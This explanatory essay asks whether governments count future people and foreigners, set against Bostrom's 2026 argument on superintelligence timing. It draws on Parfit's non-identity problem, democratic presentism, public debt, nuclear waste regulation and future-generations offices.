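# How voters and governments weigh future people and foreigners, and what this means for decisions about AI timing

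## The question and five standards a government might use

Public decisions affect many people who have no vote in them. Some live in other countries, and others do not exist yet. A rule on carbon emissions or nuclear waste, for example, will affect people not yet conceived, whose identity, and perhaps existence, depends on what the government does now. A government that compares two policies has to decide, openly or by habit, whose gains and losses to count. Whose do governments count in practice, and is that group wider or narrower than everyone now alive?

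The question took its present form in a 2026 dispute about artificial intelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asked when humanity should build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He answered from the standpoint of people who already exist, leaving out anyone who might come later. Critics objected that no society makes decisions on that basis, and Bostrom replied that societies mostly use a far narrower one. Both claims are hard to assess without knowing the alternatives, most of which philosophers have already described.

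### The person-affecting view and the impersonal standard

Bostrom calls his standpoint "person-affecting". Philosophers use the term for a family of views on which an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this attitude, quoted in Greaves's survey of the field, *Population axiology*, is "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Suppose a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy. On a person-affecting view, nothing has gone wrong, because the decision wasn't bad for anyone.

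Under the impersonal standard, a choice can be worse even if no particular person loses out. The standard compares whole outcomes and counts everyone who would exist under each choice. In its simplest version, the value of an outcome is the number of people multiplied by their average well-being, so a happy child who is never born counts as a loss. This version ranks a trillion people with a well-being of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, above ten billion people with a well-being of 80 each, because the totals are 1,000 billion and 800 billion. Derek Parfit, whose work in the 1980s shaped this debate, called that the repugnant conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem*, most moral philosophers still find it repugnant, though some disagree and others argue that almost every credible theory leads to some form of it.

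Person-affecting views also have problems, which depend on which people a given version counts. Bostrom's version counts only people who exist now. Greaves notes that, as a moral theory, this appears to have "few, if any, serious defenders". It implies that a future in which everyone lives in bliss is no better than one in which the same number of people live in hell, provided that none of them is alive yet. Other versions count everyone who will actually live, or everyone who will exist whichever option we pick, and Greaves presents a damaging case against each. Even so, Bostrom's version remains a candidate for describing how governments behave, and it might fit a finance ministry rather well.

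### The non-identity problem

Extending the person-affecting view to cover future people would not fix it for most large public policies. Parfit showed that these policies do not make future people worse off than they would otherwise have been, even when they lead to harms such as someone being poisoned by buried waste 300 years later.

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagined a community that has to choose between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least two centuries. The risky one gives a somewhat higher standard of living in the meantime but carries a danger for the further future. The community chooses the risky one, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands of people.

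The choice was not worse for the victims of the catastrophe, because they would never have lived under the safe policy, and their lives are worth living even with the catastrophe. A different energy policy changes the details of everyone's life, including who marries whom and when couples conceive. A child conceived some months later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different child. Even small events can change who is born. Parfit pointed out that when the British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, this must have shifted the timing of thousands of conceptions. Such changes spread with each generation, until after about two centuries nobody alive would have been born under the other policy. The non-identity problem is that if whatever is bad must be bad for someone, the community did nothing bad.

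Parfit compared this case with one in which a technician, out of laziness, fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leads to a similar catastrophe two centuries later. The same people would have been born either way, so the technician made them worse off. On a person-affecting view that covers future people, there is therefore an objection to the technician's choice but not to the community's, even if the death tolls are identical.

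Parfit thought the difference has no moral importance. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, supports this with two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying. The other would advise women with a different, temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving. Each programme would lead to 1,000 healthy children being born each year instead of 1,000 disabled ones, but only the treatment during pregnancy would make any particular child better off. Parfit judged the two equally worthwhile and reported that more acquaintances agreed than did not, but had earlier conceded that there was no adequate reply yet to people who see the matter differently.

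Parfit instead proposed comparing the people who would live under each of two policies. If the number of people is the same either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. The two groups don't need to have any members in common. Many people who worry about "future generations" probably have something like this in mind, even if they would describe it as harm to particular descendants.

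### The five standards and three test cases

A government could draw on these ideas in at least five ways.

The *living-citizens standard* counts only the interests of the deciding state's current citizens. The *existing-people standard* counts the interests of everyone alive now, in every country, and nobody else's. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses this second standard.

The *preference-inclusive standard* also counts only living people, but it includes what they want for their children, their country and humanity after they die. It addresses an objection Jan Kulveit made in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that a sum of healthy life-years leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have these wishes.

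The *expected-population standard* counts the welfare of everyone alive or expected to live, but does not count having fewer people as a loss. A government can apply it to one country or to the world. Its neutrality about population size comes from person-affecting views, and it requires Parfit's comparison to avoid the non-identity problem. Finally, the *impersonal standard* counts everyone who would exist under each choice, so preventing good future lives is itself a loss.

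Three cases show how the standards differ. In the first, a country can bury waste cheaply, knowing that it will poison people in 300 years. In the second, everyone now alive becomes infertile but lives out a happy life. In the third, a cheap treatment would save foreigners' lives but would not benefit the paying country's citizens.

| Standard | Waste that will poison people in 300 years | Universal infertility, happy lives for everyone now alive | Cheap treatment that saves foreigners |
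|---|---|---|---|
| Living-citizens | No objection: no citizen now alive will be there | No loss: every living citizen does well | No reason to pay: the patients are not citizens |
| Existing-people | No objection: nobody now alive will be there | No loss: everyone now alive does well | Pay: a foreign patient counts as much as a citizen |
| Preference-inclusive | Some objection, as strong as living people's wish to spare their successors | Grave loss, if living people strongly want descendants and a future for humanity | Pay: the patients are living people |
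| Expected-population | Strong objection: those who live then will be worse off than those who would have lived | No loss: nobody who does live is worse off, and smaller numbers do not matter | Applied to the world, pay; applied to one country, no reason to |
| Impersonal | Strong objection, for the same reason and for any good lives the poison prevents | Immense loss: all the good lives that would have followed | Pay: the patients count, and so do any children they go on to have |

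Some of these verdicts are less certain than they look in a table. For example, "Nobody now alive will be there" assumes ordinary lifespans. In his timing model, Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence could raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years, in which case many present citizens would still be alive to drink the water.

The preference-inclusive verdict on the waste depends on what people want. Three hundred years is ten generations or more. Parfit observed that common-sense morality gives special weight to one's children and somewhat less to their children. The objection to the waste could be quite weak if people's wishes fade at a similar pace, but strong if they also care how humanity in general fares. The verdict on the foreign treatment assumes that living people in every country count. A government could restrict the standard to its own citizens, in which case the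 patients would matter only as far as those citizens cared about them.

A different worry about the infertility case is that people may not be able to live happily knowing that they are the last. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, doubted that they could. He took the scenario from P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which no birth has occurred for over twenty-five years, because nobody in it need die early. He expected widespread apathy and despair in such a world. Cancer research would lose its point, since a cure might come too late to help many people, and perhaps even books, food and sex would lose some of their appeal. If that is right, universal infertility would in practice be a disaster on all five standards, including the narrowest. Scheffler admitted that this was speculation, and it rests on imagination and a novel rather than data. Assuming that people live happily is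 still useful, because it lets us consider the loss of future people separately from the misery of present ones.

Scheffler also gave a reason to take the preference-inclusive standard seriously. Suppose you learn that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Few people would be indifferent just because they won't be there to see it. So we care about things other than our own experiences, and a standard that counts only living people's experiences leaves out something they value.

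A person might also mourn the end of humanity for a reason that none of the five standards captures. *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts the aim of having as many happy lives as possible with the view that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth sustaining for its own sake. If it does, extinction would be bad even if extra lives added no value and nobody living minded. So a politician who calls universal infertility a catastrophe does not necessarily endorse the impersonal standard, and may be thinking of voters' wish for grandchildren or the value of the species itself.

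The expected-population standard also has a logical problem. It seems to imply that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before, but Greaves, following the philosopher John Broome, shows that this cannot be right. If it were, a world where an extra person has a well-being of 5 and a world where the same person has a well-being of 100 would each be exactly as good as the world without that person, and therefore as good as each other. Yet the world with 100 is plainly better. The problem arises only when a policy changes the size of the population, and Parfit thought we could ignore such effects in most cases because we cannot predict them. With infertility we can predict them perfectly, so the standard is weakest there.

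### What "discounting" can mean

People often say that governments "discount" the future or foreigners. "Discounting" can mean caring less about someone, being less sure of the effects on them, or leaving them out altogether.

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analysis reduces the value of later costs and benefits. It can express pure time preference, a plain lack of concern that gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later, and not because of risk, growth or uncertainty. Parfit calculated that at 5 percent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. At the same rate, one death next year outweighs about two million deaths from the buried waste 300 years from now. Parfit thought this indefensible. In a companion chapter with the same main title, *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he remarked that nobody proposes to care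 less about the effects of our acts at so many percent per yard of distance.

Officials can account for uncertainty without valuing future lives less. Suppose they expect the waste to kill 10,000 people unless someone finds a remedy first, and they put the chance of a remedy at 90 percent. They should then expect 1,000 deaths, each of which can still count in full. Parfit called this a probabilistic discount rate and warned against confusing it with discounting for time, because predictions do not become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year. Some become more reliable over longer periods, such as the prediction that a steel drum will have rusted through. Discount rates used in practice can also reflect other considerations, such as the expectation that later generations will be richer and so gain less from an extra dollar.

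In cost-benefit analysis, a person has standing if their gains and losses count at all. Foreign patients have no standing under the living-citizens standard, so their gains and losses get zero weight, however many patients there are and however well the treatment works.

One can write the three together. If *N* people will suffer a harm should it occur, and *p* is the probability that it occurs, then the harm that enters the government's calculation is

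*s* × *w* × *p* × *N*,

where *w* is the weight the government gives to each victim and *s* is 1 if the victims have standing and 0 if they do not. A government that ignores the waste may have a low *p*, a low *w* or an *s* of zero, and its inaction alone will not reveal which. A better forecast might. If officials learn for certain that the waste will kill people, a government that was merely unsure now has a reason to act, and one that cares less about later deaths has a reason to act if there are enough of them. Where future people have no standing, the new forecast changes nothing.

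## The view that public decisions mainly serve living citizens

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that societies use a "far narrower basis" than his paper does. He wrote that voters and governments usually place little weight on people who might come into existence in future millennia, and that they care relatively little about people now alive in other countries.

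When a critic asked for evidence, Bostrom put the claim more modestly. He said that governments do not follow any moral view consistently, but that they are "less badly approximated" by the aim of benefiting current citizens than by neutrality among all the people who might ever exist. He noted that governments spend much less on managing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on amenities for the current population. They also borrow heavily to pay for current consumption, so their net spending on future generations may even be negative. He added that the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group he used to direct, had helped with efforts to get British policymakers to consider future generations, and that these efforts had made very limited progress.

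The modest claim is almost certainly true, but Bostrom compares the living-citizens standard with an extreme alternative. Neutrality among all possible people is the most demanding form of the impersonal standard, and probably no government has ever come close to it. His comparison doesn't show whether the living-citizens standard describes governments better than less extreme alternatives, such as the preference-inclusive standard or the expected-population standard applied to one country.

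The word "narrower" also doesn't fully describe a government that neglects foreigners but gives some weight to its citizens' great-grandchildren. Its basis is narrower than that of Bostrom's paper because it leaves out foreigners, but wider because it includes future people. Even strong evidence about how governments treat foreigners can't show how much they care about the future. The critic made a similar point and held that governments do care about posterity but are bad at predicting what will affect it.

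Another commenter took Bostrom's side, citing falling birth rates and the steady rise in carbon emissions despite decades of debate. Birth rates are weak evidence, since a couple with one child may still care a great deal about the world their great-grandchildren will live in. Emissions are better evidence, but every country has a reason to let others pay for cutting them, so emissions would probably be too high even if each government cared about its citizens' descendants. The best case for Bostrom's view comes from political scientists and theorists, who have described how democratic institutions favour people who are present.

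### Political presentism

In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) called the bias in laws towards present over future generations "presentism" and traced it to four causes. People tend to prefer the immediate to the distant, and a responsive government turns that preference into policy. An old and influential argument for democracy, which Thompson quotes from John Stuart Mill, is that people are the best guardians of their own interests, and this leads representatives to focus on the views of people who can express them. Officials hold power for a limited time, so even well-meaning ones want results before they leave. Older voters are numerous and benefit considerably from public policy. Social Security, the American public pension, creates tax obligations for younger citizens and for children who cannot expect a proportionate return.

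Mill's argument is the most interesting of these because it treats presentism as a by-product of democracy working as it should. Thompson accepted that the bias is partly a virtue, because democracies are less inclined than other governments to sacrifice a living generation for a distant goal, and less vulnerable to the utopians and revolutionaries who demand such sacrifices. He still thought the bias was serious enough to need a remedy, and proposed that present citizens act as trustees of the democratic process for future citizens.

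Thompson distinguished presentism from ordinary short-sightedness, in which a government neglects the later lives of the same people it serves now. He regarded short-sightedness as a failure of prudence more than of morality, and as easier to fix. Young voters may agree to pay for old people's benefits because they will be old one day, but they can't make that bargain with people who will be born after they die.

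The distinction matters a lot for Bostrom's claim because the living-citizens standard covers each citizen's whole life, including the interests that a 20-year-old today will have at 70. A government that ignores problems forty years away is failing many of its living citizens. Much of what people call short-termism is therefore, if anything, evidence that governments fall short of this standard rather than follow it.

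*Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) reported that the main US Social Security trust fund would run out around 2033. Boston chose this case because the modelling is straightforward, the options are clear, and everyone involved understands that current policy is unsustainable, yet policymakers kept delaying action. Neither poor foresight nor indifference to the unborn can explain the delay, since most of the people who would be drawing pensions in 2033 were already adults in 2014.

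Boston spoke to about 100 people, including politicians and civil servants, and none seriously questioned that democracies lean towards the short term. These are insiders' impressions rather than a measurement, and they don't separate neglect of future people from neglect of living people's own futures.

### Why the incentives favour people who are present

The most basic cause is that unborn people cannot put pressure on anyone. In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, Caney quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The nonexistent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless." Two of the main reasons to want democracy are that the people affected by a policy can tell the government what is going wrong and can vote it out if it doesn't listen. Caney points out that people who don't exist yet can do neither, so anyone who finds these reasons convincing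 should expect democracies to treat future people worse than voters. The argument is strong because it would hold even if voters were patient and terms of office were long.

The usual remedy for exclusion is to extend the vote, but Thompson notes that this can't help future citizens, because they cannot be citizens now. They cannot go to court either, although living people can sometimes bring a case for their sake.

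Foreigners have no vote, but they have somewhat more influence than future people because they can protest and their governments can bargain or retaliate. Someone poisoned in 300 years by waste buried today cannot pressure or punish the officials who buried it.

Over long periods, a country's future citizens become hard to tell apart from future foreigners. Thompson argues that the future citizens of a democracy are just as likely to descend from another country's present population, and that the state may not survive in its current form. A government that wants to protect its citizens in 2300, but not foreigners, may have no way of knowing who those citizens will be.

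Short terms of office add a separate problem, which does not depend on voters being short-sighted. MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*, illustrates this with an imaginary government that can afford only one of two policies, an economic stimulus or a plan to improve education. The two have about the same cost, the same chance of working and the same public support, but the stimulus pays off before the next election and the education plan does so gradually over 15 to 30 years. The government has a stronger incentive to choose the stimulus because it can claim credit for the results, whereas credit for the education plan may go to whoever holds office decades later. Caney repeats a story about David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who was asked in 1981 about the long-term funding of Social Security. He supposedly saw no reason to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem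 in 2010".

Many long-term policies also impose costs before they do any good. Jacobs (2004), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Timing*, calls a policy an investment if it imposes short-term costs on society and dedicates the resources to a later purpose. The creation of Social Security in 1935 did nothing for Americans who were already old and poor, because the programme paid benefits only to people who had contributed while working. A politician who proposes such a policy has to ask people for money now and persuade them to trust that the benefit will come later. Experiments have tried to measure how much this delay puts voters off.

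They have some reason to be suspicious, because a government cannot bind its successors. MacKenzie points out that a carbon tax is worth its cost only if later governments keep it. Australia abolished its carbon tax in 2014. Boston notes that this risk weakens the case for acting at all, since there is little point in making hard choices if somebody will undo them before they bring any benefit. Caney adds that it weakens international agreements too, because other countries know that a promise may not outlast the government that made it.

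Offices meant to represent future people face the same danger. Britain set up a Sustainable Development Commission in 2000 and closed it in 2011. Israel's Commission for Future Generations lasted from 2001 to 2006. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008, but a new government abolished the post in 2011 and gave the task to a deputy of the general rights commissioner. Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future has lasted since 1993, though Caney describes its remit as quite limited. Closing these bodies was politically easier than closing a pension office would be.

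Finally, long-term policies often take something from people who are already organised to defend it. A coal company knows roughly what a carbon tax will cost it and can pay lobbyists to fight the tax, while many of the people who would benefit haven't been born. *Governing for the long term* (Jacobs, 2011), a study of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, lists three hurdles for such policies: electoral risk, the difficulty of predicting complex effects, and institutional capacity. Institutional capacity includes how far political institutions let the groups that would lose from a policy block it.

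Some countries overcome these obstacles more easily. *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* (2019) compares climate policy across high-income democracies and finds that proportional electoral systems make politicians safer from electoral defeat, which lets them impose short-term costs on voters. Regular negotiation between the state and industry also helps, because the government can reduce opposition by compensating the losers. This fits Bostrom's picture fairly well, since costly policies for the future go ahead when living voters cannot easily punish politicians for them and the government has compensated the living people who would lose most.

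### Are democracies really so short-sighted?

MacKenzie thinks that arguments of this kind overemphasize elections. Citizens can also influence policy through referendums, courts, protests and interest groups, none of which run on a four-year cycle. Public debate can also change what people want, so a government that responds to voters need not be permanently short-sighted.

Elected governments differ widely in how much they provide for the future. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, according to Jacobs's 2004 paper, Belgium's public debt rose from 50 to 120 percent of national income, while Britain's fell from about 75 percent to below 30. In the late 1990s, public spending on education ranged from 3.5 percent of GDP in Japan to 6.5 percent in Norway. South Korea harvested less than a tenth of its annual forest growth, while Belgium and Finland harvested almost three-quarters of theirs. All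 these governments faced regular elections, so elections alone can't determine how much a country invests in its future. Boston, quoting the US Government Accountability Office, gives the interstate highways and the 1977 and 1983 Social Security reforms as examples of American foresight.

These examples show that democracies are not always short-sighted, but they are much weaker evidence against the view that democracies mainly serve living citizens, because a government could do all of this while giving no weight to people not yet conceived. A country that spends heavily on schools is investing in children who are already alive. Drivers who saw work on the interstate highways begin could expect to use them, and the pension reforms protected people who were already paying in. Even a forest can mature within the lifetime of a young voter.

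A better test would be a policy that burdens living citizens and brings almost all its benefits after they die. Nuclear waste rules come close, which is why Bostrom's critic relied on them.

### What public debt shows

Public debt seems to be the clearest case of a government taking from future people. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, expects a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, summarizes CBO's longer projection in *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*. Federal debt was about 99 percent of GDP at the end of the 2025 fiscal year. Under current policy, CBO projects that it will reach 129 percent in 2040 and 175 percent in 2056, even before accounting for the Supreme Court ruling that struck down some of the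 government's tariffs.

Still, the size of the government's debt does not measure how much it burdens later generations. When the government borrows from its own citizens, future taxpayers pay the interest, but future bondholders receive it. Later generations as a whole can lose a lot if the borrowing reduces investment, if the higher taxes harm the economy, or if the interest goes abroad.

Much also depends on what the money buys. If a government borrows to build a railway that lasts eighty years, it is reasonable for people who ride it in sixty years to help pay. Some federal spending does build things that last, but Bostrom's phrase "current consumption" seems fair for most of it. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which also campaigns against high debt, reports that 42 percent of federal spending in 2024 went on health and retirement benefits for adults. Interest and defence took 13 percent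 each. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* attributes the rising debt to a persistent gap between revenue and non-interest spending, and to growing interest on existing debt.

A stronger objection is that later people will probably be richer. At an interest rate of 3.5 percent, interest on the government's debt would cost about 3.5 percent of GDP at the 2025 level of debt and about 6.1 percent at the level projected for 2056, a difference of roughly 2.7 percentage points. If income per person grows by only 1 percent a year, Americans in 2056 will be about a third richer than Americans are now. They could pay the extra interest and still be far better off than the people who ran up the debt.

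Thompson considered the argument that future people need no special attention because they will be better off. He replied that knowledge and technology may not compensate them for large and often irreversible harms, such as damage to the atmosphere. His reply is convincing for climate change but less so for debt, which a richer country can pay down. A government that counted future people in full might even choose to borrow from them, since an extra dollar does more good for someone poorer. Heavy borrowing is therefore compatible with the expected-population standard if growth continues and the debt does not cause a crisis.

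Many of the people who will pay for government borrowing are also already alive. An American who is 25 in 2026 will be 55 in 2056, and probably near the peak of their earnings. Thirty years of borrowing therefore takes a good deal from young living citizens, so it is weak evidence of how much weight a government gives to people not yet conceived.

### What spending shows

Spending on children partly tests the institutional argument, because children are living citizens who can't vote. Urban Institute's *Kids' Share* (2025), a series on public spending for children, notes that they can't lobby for public resources either. If governments served living citizens equally, not having a vote would make no difference.

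In 2024 the US federal government spent $532 billion on children, or 8 percent of its budget, according to the Peterson Foundation. It spent more than that on interest, and six times as much per older person as per child. *Federal Budget Overlooks Children* (2026), from San Diego for Every Child, reports that the Urban Institute expects the children's share to fall to about 6 percent by 2035.

The federal figures exaggerate the gap. They leave out tax reductions for families, and American schools get most of their money from state and local governments. Old people also need more medical care, and today's children will grow old and may collect the same benefits. But the politics look much as Thompson would predict. Lesley, in *Who Does the Federal Budget Actually Work For?*, summarises a Wharton report that explains the pattern by the fact that older people vote and middle-aged workers support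 programmes for the old because they expect to use them. Transfers to the young have no comparable support. Unborn people are presumably in an even weaker position, because they have no parents in the electorate worrying about them.

Bostrom's other comparison, between spending on long-term protection and spending on present amenities, is harder to assess because he gave no figures and budget totals could mislead. Storing waste safely may cost less than paying pensions, however much a government cares about the people that storage protects. Governments also provide much long-term protection through regulation, which companies and households pay for outside public budgets.

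The benefit of an extra dollar of protection would be more informative. Caney cites an estimate by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra that a dollar spent on preparing for disasters prevents about $15 of future damage. If that is roughly right, governments are passing up very good investments. But floods and hurricanes mostly hurt people who are alive when the government decides how much to spend, so a government that looked after its living citizens properly would already be spending more.

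## The view that governments care about posterity but cannot foresee it

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic of Bostrom whom another participant calls Oliver argued that governments put "enormous weight" on people not yet conceived. The critic pointed out that governments plan climate regulation many decades ahead and design nuclear waste policies to contain the waste for hundreds of years. In the critic's view, governments routinely plan past their citizens' life expectancy and, if anything, further ahead than they can predict. The critic attributes short-sighted policy to the difficulty of prediction, not a lack of concern.

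Human extinction would then be an exception, because its result is easy to predict. A government can't know what its people will need in 2200, but it knows that extinction would leave it without a country. The critic was "very confident" that practically any elected politician would call universal infertility an extreme catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily.

The critic conceded that governments care less about future people than about present ones, and guessed that this was true of the critic too. But the critic objected that Bostrom's paper assumes indifference to human extinction as long as everyone alive gets to live out their days happily, which is a much stronger assumption. Someone can care less about future people and still be far from indifferent to extinction.

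Nuclear waste rules are good evidence that governments give some weight to people in the distant future. There is much less evidence that ignorance of the future is the only reason they don't do more. Extinction is a separate matter, because a government that cares about the welfare of future people may not care whether any exist.

### Nuclear waste

The critic's figure of hundreds of years is far too low. On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government licensed the company Posiva to run Onkalo, a repository for spent nuclear fuel about 430 metres underground. It is the first such repository in the world with permission to operate, according to OKDiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026), although it must still pass a final inspection. Posiva expects to bury about 3,300 copper canisters and finish in the 2120s. Workers will then seal the tunnels, and the state will take responsibility for the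 fuel.

Finnish law sets no date after which buried nuclear waste no longer has to be safe. *Disposal of Nuclear Waste*, a guide from the country's radiation safety authority, STUK, sets out the main requirements. Buried waste must never expose people to more radiation than the level considered acceptable at the time of burial, and safety must not depend on anyone monitoring the site. For at least several thousand years, the annual dose to the most exposed group must stay below 0.1 millisieverts, a small fraction of what people receive from natural sources. Designers must calculate this dose for an imaginary family or small village that lives off the land near the site, with a small lake and a shallow well. For the period after that, when no one can reliably estimate doses, the guide instead limits how much of each radioactive substance may escape, so that the effects are no greater than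 those of natural radioactive material in the earth's crust.

American rules cover even longer periods. The original standard for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada, limited doses for 10,000 years. According to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, a federal appeals court rejected that period in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences had recommended protecting people at the time of peak risk, whenever that came. The revised rule, EPA (2008), protects people for a million years after disposal. It allows 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years and 1 millisievert a year after that. The looser later limit might reflect less concern for people that far in the future or less confidence in the calculations.

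Living people also benefit from burying waste, since otherwise somebody has to guard it. But part of the burden at Onkalo is hard to explain that way. Posiva applied for its licence in late 2021, and the government asked STUK for an opinion by the end of 2023. STUK missed that deadline and two later ones. In its December 2025 statement, *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, STUK said the main remaining uncertainties concerned safety over at least tens of thousands of years, far beyond the lifetime of any living Finn. Posiva had switched to a different clay for surrounding the canisters and still had to show that it would work. STUK gave its approval only in August 2026.

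Antena 3's *Deșeuri nucleare îngropate la peste 400 m adâncime* describes Onkalo as a $1.16 billion project that took 22 years to prepare. That puts the cost of this concern at about $9 a year for each of Finland's 5.6 million people, though a century of operation will presumably add a good deal. Little of this would show up in the comparison of government spending that Bostrom proposed, because Finland makes the nuclear industry provide for the cost of its waste. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* notes that Posiva itself has joined the national system for doing so.

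Still, we can't tell from a price this low whether Finns would pay ten times as much for the same protection. Finland is also unusual, since most of the world's dangerous nuclear waste is still in temporary storage some seventy years after the first nuclear power stations opened. A government can write a rule that covers a million years for much less than it costs to build a facility that complies with it.

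Finland's radiation dose limits are compatible with giving people in the distant future the same weight as people today. In normal operation, Onkalo may expose people living nearby to only 0.01 millisieverts a year, a tenth of the limit for people thousands of years from now. But the two limits cover different conditions. Under STUK's *Regulation on the Safety of Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018), the long-term limit must also hold if some of the barriers around the waste degrade. When something foreseeable goes wrong during operation, the limit for people living nearby rises to 0.1 millisieverts, the same as the long-term limit.

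Of the five standards, the expected-population standard best fits these rules, which protect whoever lives near the site without requiring proof that this person would have existed under a different policy. The preference-inclusive standard could also explain the rules, if enough living people want to protect their successors. The living-citizens and existing-people standards could justify safe storage for a century or so, but not a delay over how clay behaves in the very distant future.

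### Is ignorance the reason for short-sighted policy?

Governments wrote these rules despite uncertainty about the distant future, which suggests that uncertainty is not what stops them from protecting future people. The National Academy of Sciences found no scientific basis for predicting human behaviour thousands of years ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*. Regulators set limits anyway, using simple assumptions about how people would live, such as the Finnish village with its well.

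The critic could reply that copper and rock, unlike people, are unusually easy to predict, and that governments do less where the hazard is uncertain. This is probably partly true, but it doesn't explain the delay over the American pension fund, whose problems were easy to foresee. It is also hard to reconcile with the critic's view that governments plan further ahead than they can predict, because if they do, poor foresight can't be all that holds them back. Experiments on voters have since tried to separate uncertainty from impatience.

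Climate policy, the critic's other example, is weaker evidence than nuclear waste that governments care about posterity. White, in *The Future as a Democratic Resource*, agrees that officials are not indifferent to the future, and cites targets for cutting carbon emissions by 2050, well beyond the next election. White adds that governments' commitment to these targets may often be superficial, since a distant target can be a way to put off acting. But the targets aren't empty either, because agreeing on them takes long international negotiations and creates some inconvenient obligations.

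The larger problem is that 2050 isn't very far away. Bostrom's model puts the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive at about 40 years, so most of them can expect to live past that date. Cutting emissions will also benefit people born much later, but we can't tell from a target date whether officials had those people in mind. The monetary values officials put on later climate damage are more informative.

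### Offices for future generations

Some governments have created bodies to represent future people. If poor foresight were the only problem, they would need forecasters more than advocates. Creating an advocate suggests that a government also distrusts its own incentives.

The best-known example is the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. It created a commissioner who can review what these bodies do and make recommendations. The bodies must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless they have a good reason not to or prefer a different course. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped a motorway scheme near Newport that the commissioner had opposed, although cost was also a reason.

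Finland's Committee for the Future examines the government's reports on long-term issues and advises other committees, but does not normally handle legislation. It is therefore closer to the forecasting body that governments would need if their problem were poor foresight. It has lasted much longer than the British, Israeli and Hungarian offices, perhaps partly because nobody sees it as a threat.

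The newest international commitments are even weaker. The Declaration on Future Generations, which the United Nations adopted in September 2024, is not legally binding. The philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy reported in early 2025, in *Democracy and Future Generations* on the Blog of the APA, that the European Commission had appointed a commissioner for intergenerational fairness. A UN special envoy for future generations was still a proposal at the time.

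González-Ricoy also describes a problem that giving representatives more power would not solve. Future people can't appoint or dismiss their representatives, and they will disagree with one another about matters such as climate and taxes. The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that a representative might use future people, who cannot object, to advance a private agenda. The critic is right about foresight here, because even a sincere commissioner has to guess what future people will want. González-Ricoy thinks the problem is serious but manageable, for example because an independent expert might act roughly as future people would in the same circumstances.

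Like the waste rules, the Welsh Act fits the expected-population standard applied to one country, because it concerns the needs of later generations but does not set how large those generations should be. These offices also have so little power that a government that mostly serves its living citizens could create one and ignore its advice.

### Do democracies do better than autocracies?

The Intergenerational Solidarity Index is meant to measure how much countries do for future generations. Jamie McQuilkin published the first version in *Doing Justice to the Future* (2018) and revised it for a 2020 book by Roman Krznaric. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development reports that 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries in the revised index are democracies, and 21 of the 25 lowest-scoring are autocracies. There are exceptions, such as China and Vietnam, which score well according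 to Krznaric's *Intergenerational Solidarity Index*.

The index defines solidarity as investments or sacrifices *intended* to benefit future generations, but it measures results. As Roman Krznaric's *About the Index* explains, it gives each country three scores, each an average of three indicators. The environmental score covers forests, carbon footprint and low-carbon energy. The economic score covers wealth inequality, national savings and the balance of payments with other countries. The social score covers class sizes in primary schools, child mortality relative to income, and the birth rate. If we call the three scores *E*, *C* and *S*, the overall score is

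(*E* × *C* × *S*)^(1/3) × *F*^0.1,

where *F* is a fraction that falls as the country produces more oil, gas and coal per person. Multiplying the three scores makes it hard to compensate for a very bad one. A country with scores of 90, 90 and 10 gets 43 before the fossil fuel penalty, whereas a simple average would give it 63.

Much of this comparison measures how well a country treats people who are already alive, such as children in small classes and infants who survive because of better health care. A democracy that cared only about its living citizens would outscore a dictatorship that cared only about its ruling family. Richer countries may also find it easier both to stay democratic and to save for the future, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations. The result is good evidence against the view that dictators plan ahead better, but it doesn't show whether democracies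 care about people not yet conceived.

McQuilkin rejected government debt as an indicator for the index, partly on the grounds that it does not indicate short-termism, which fits the doubts about Bostrom's debt argument. The index also deliberately leaves out what a country does to foreigners. Krznaric concedes in his account of the method that some of the highest-scoring countries have policies that harm the rest of the world, such as national investment funds built on fossil fuel revenues.

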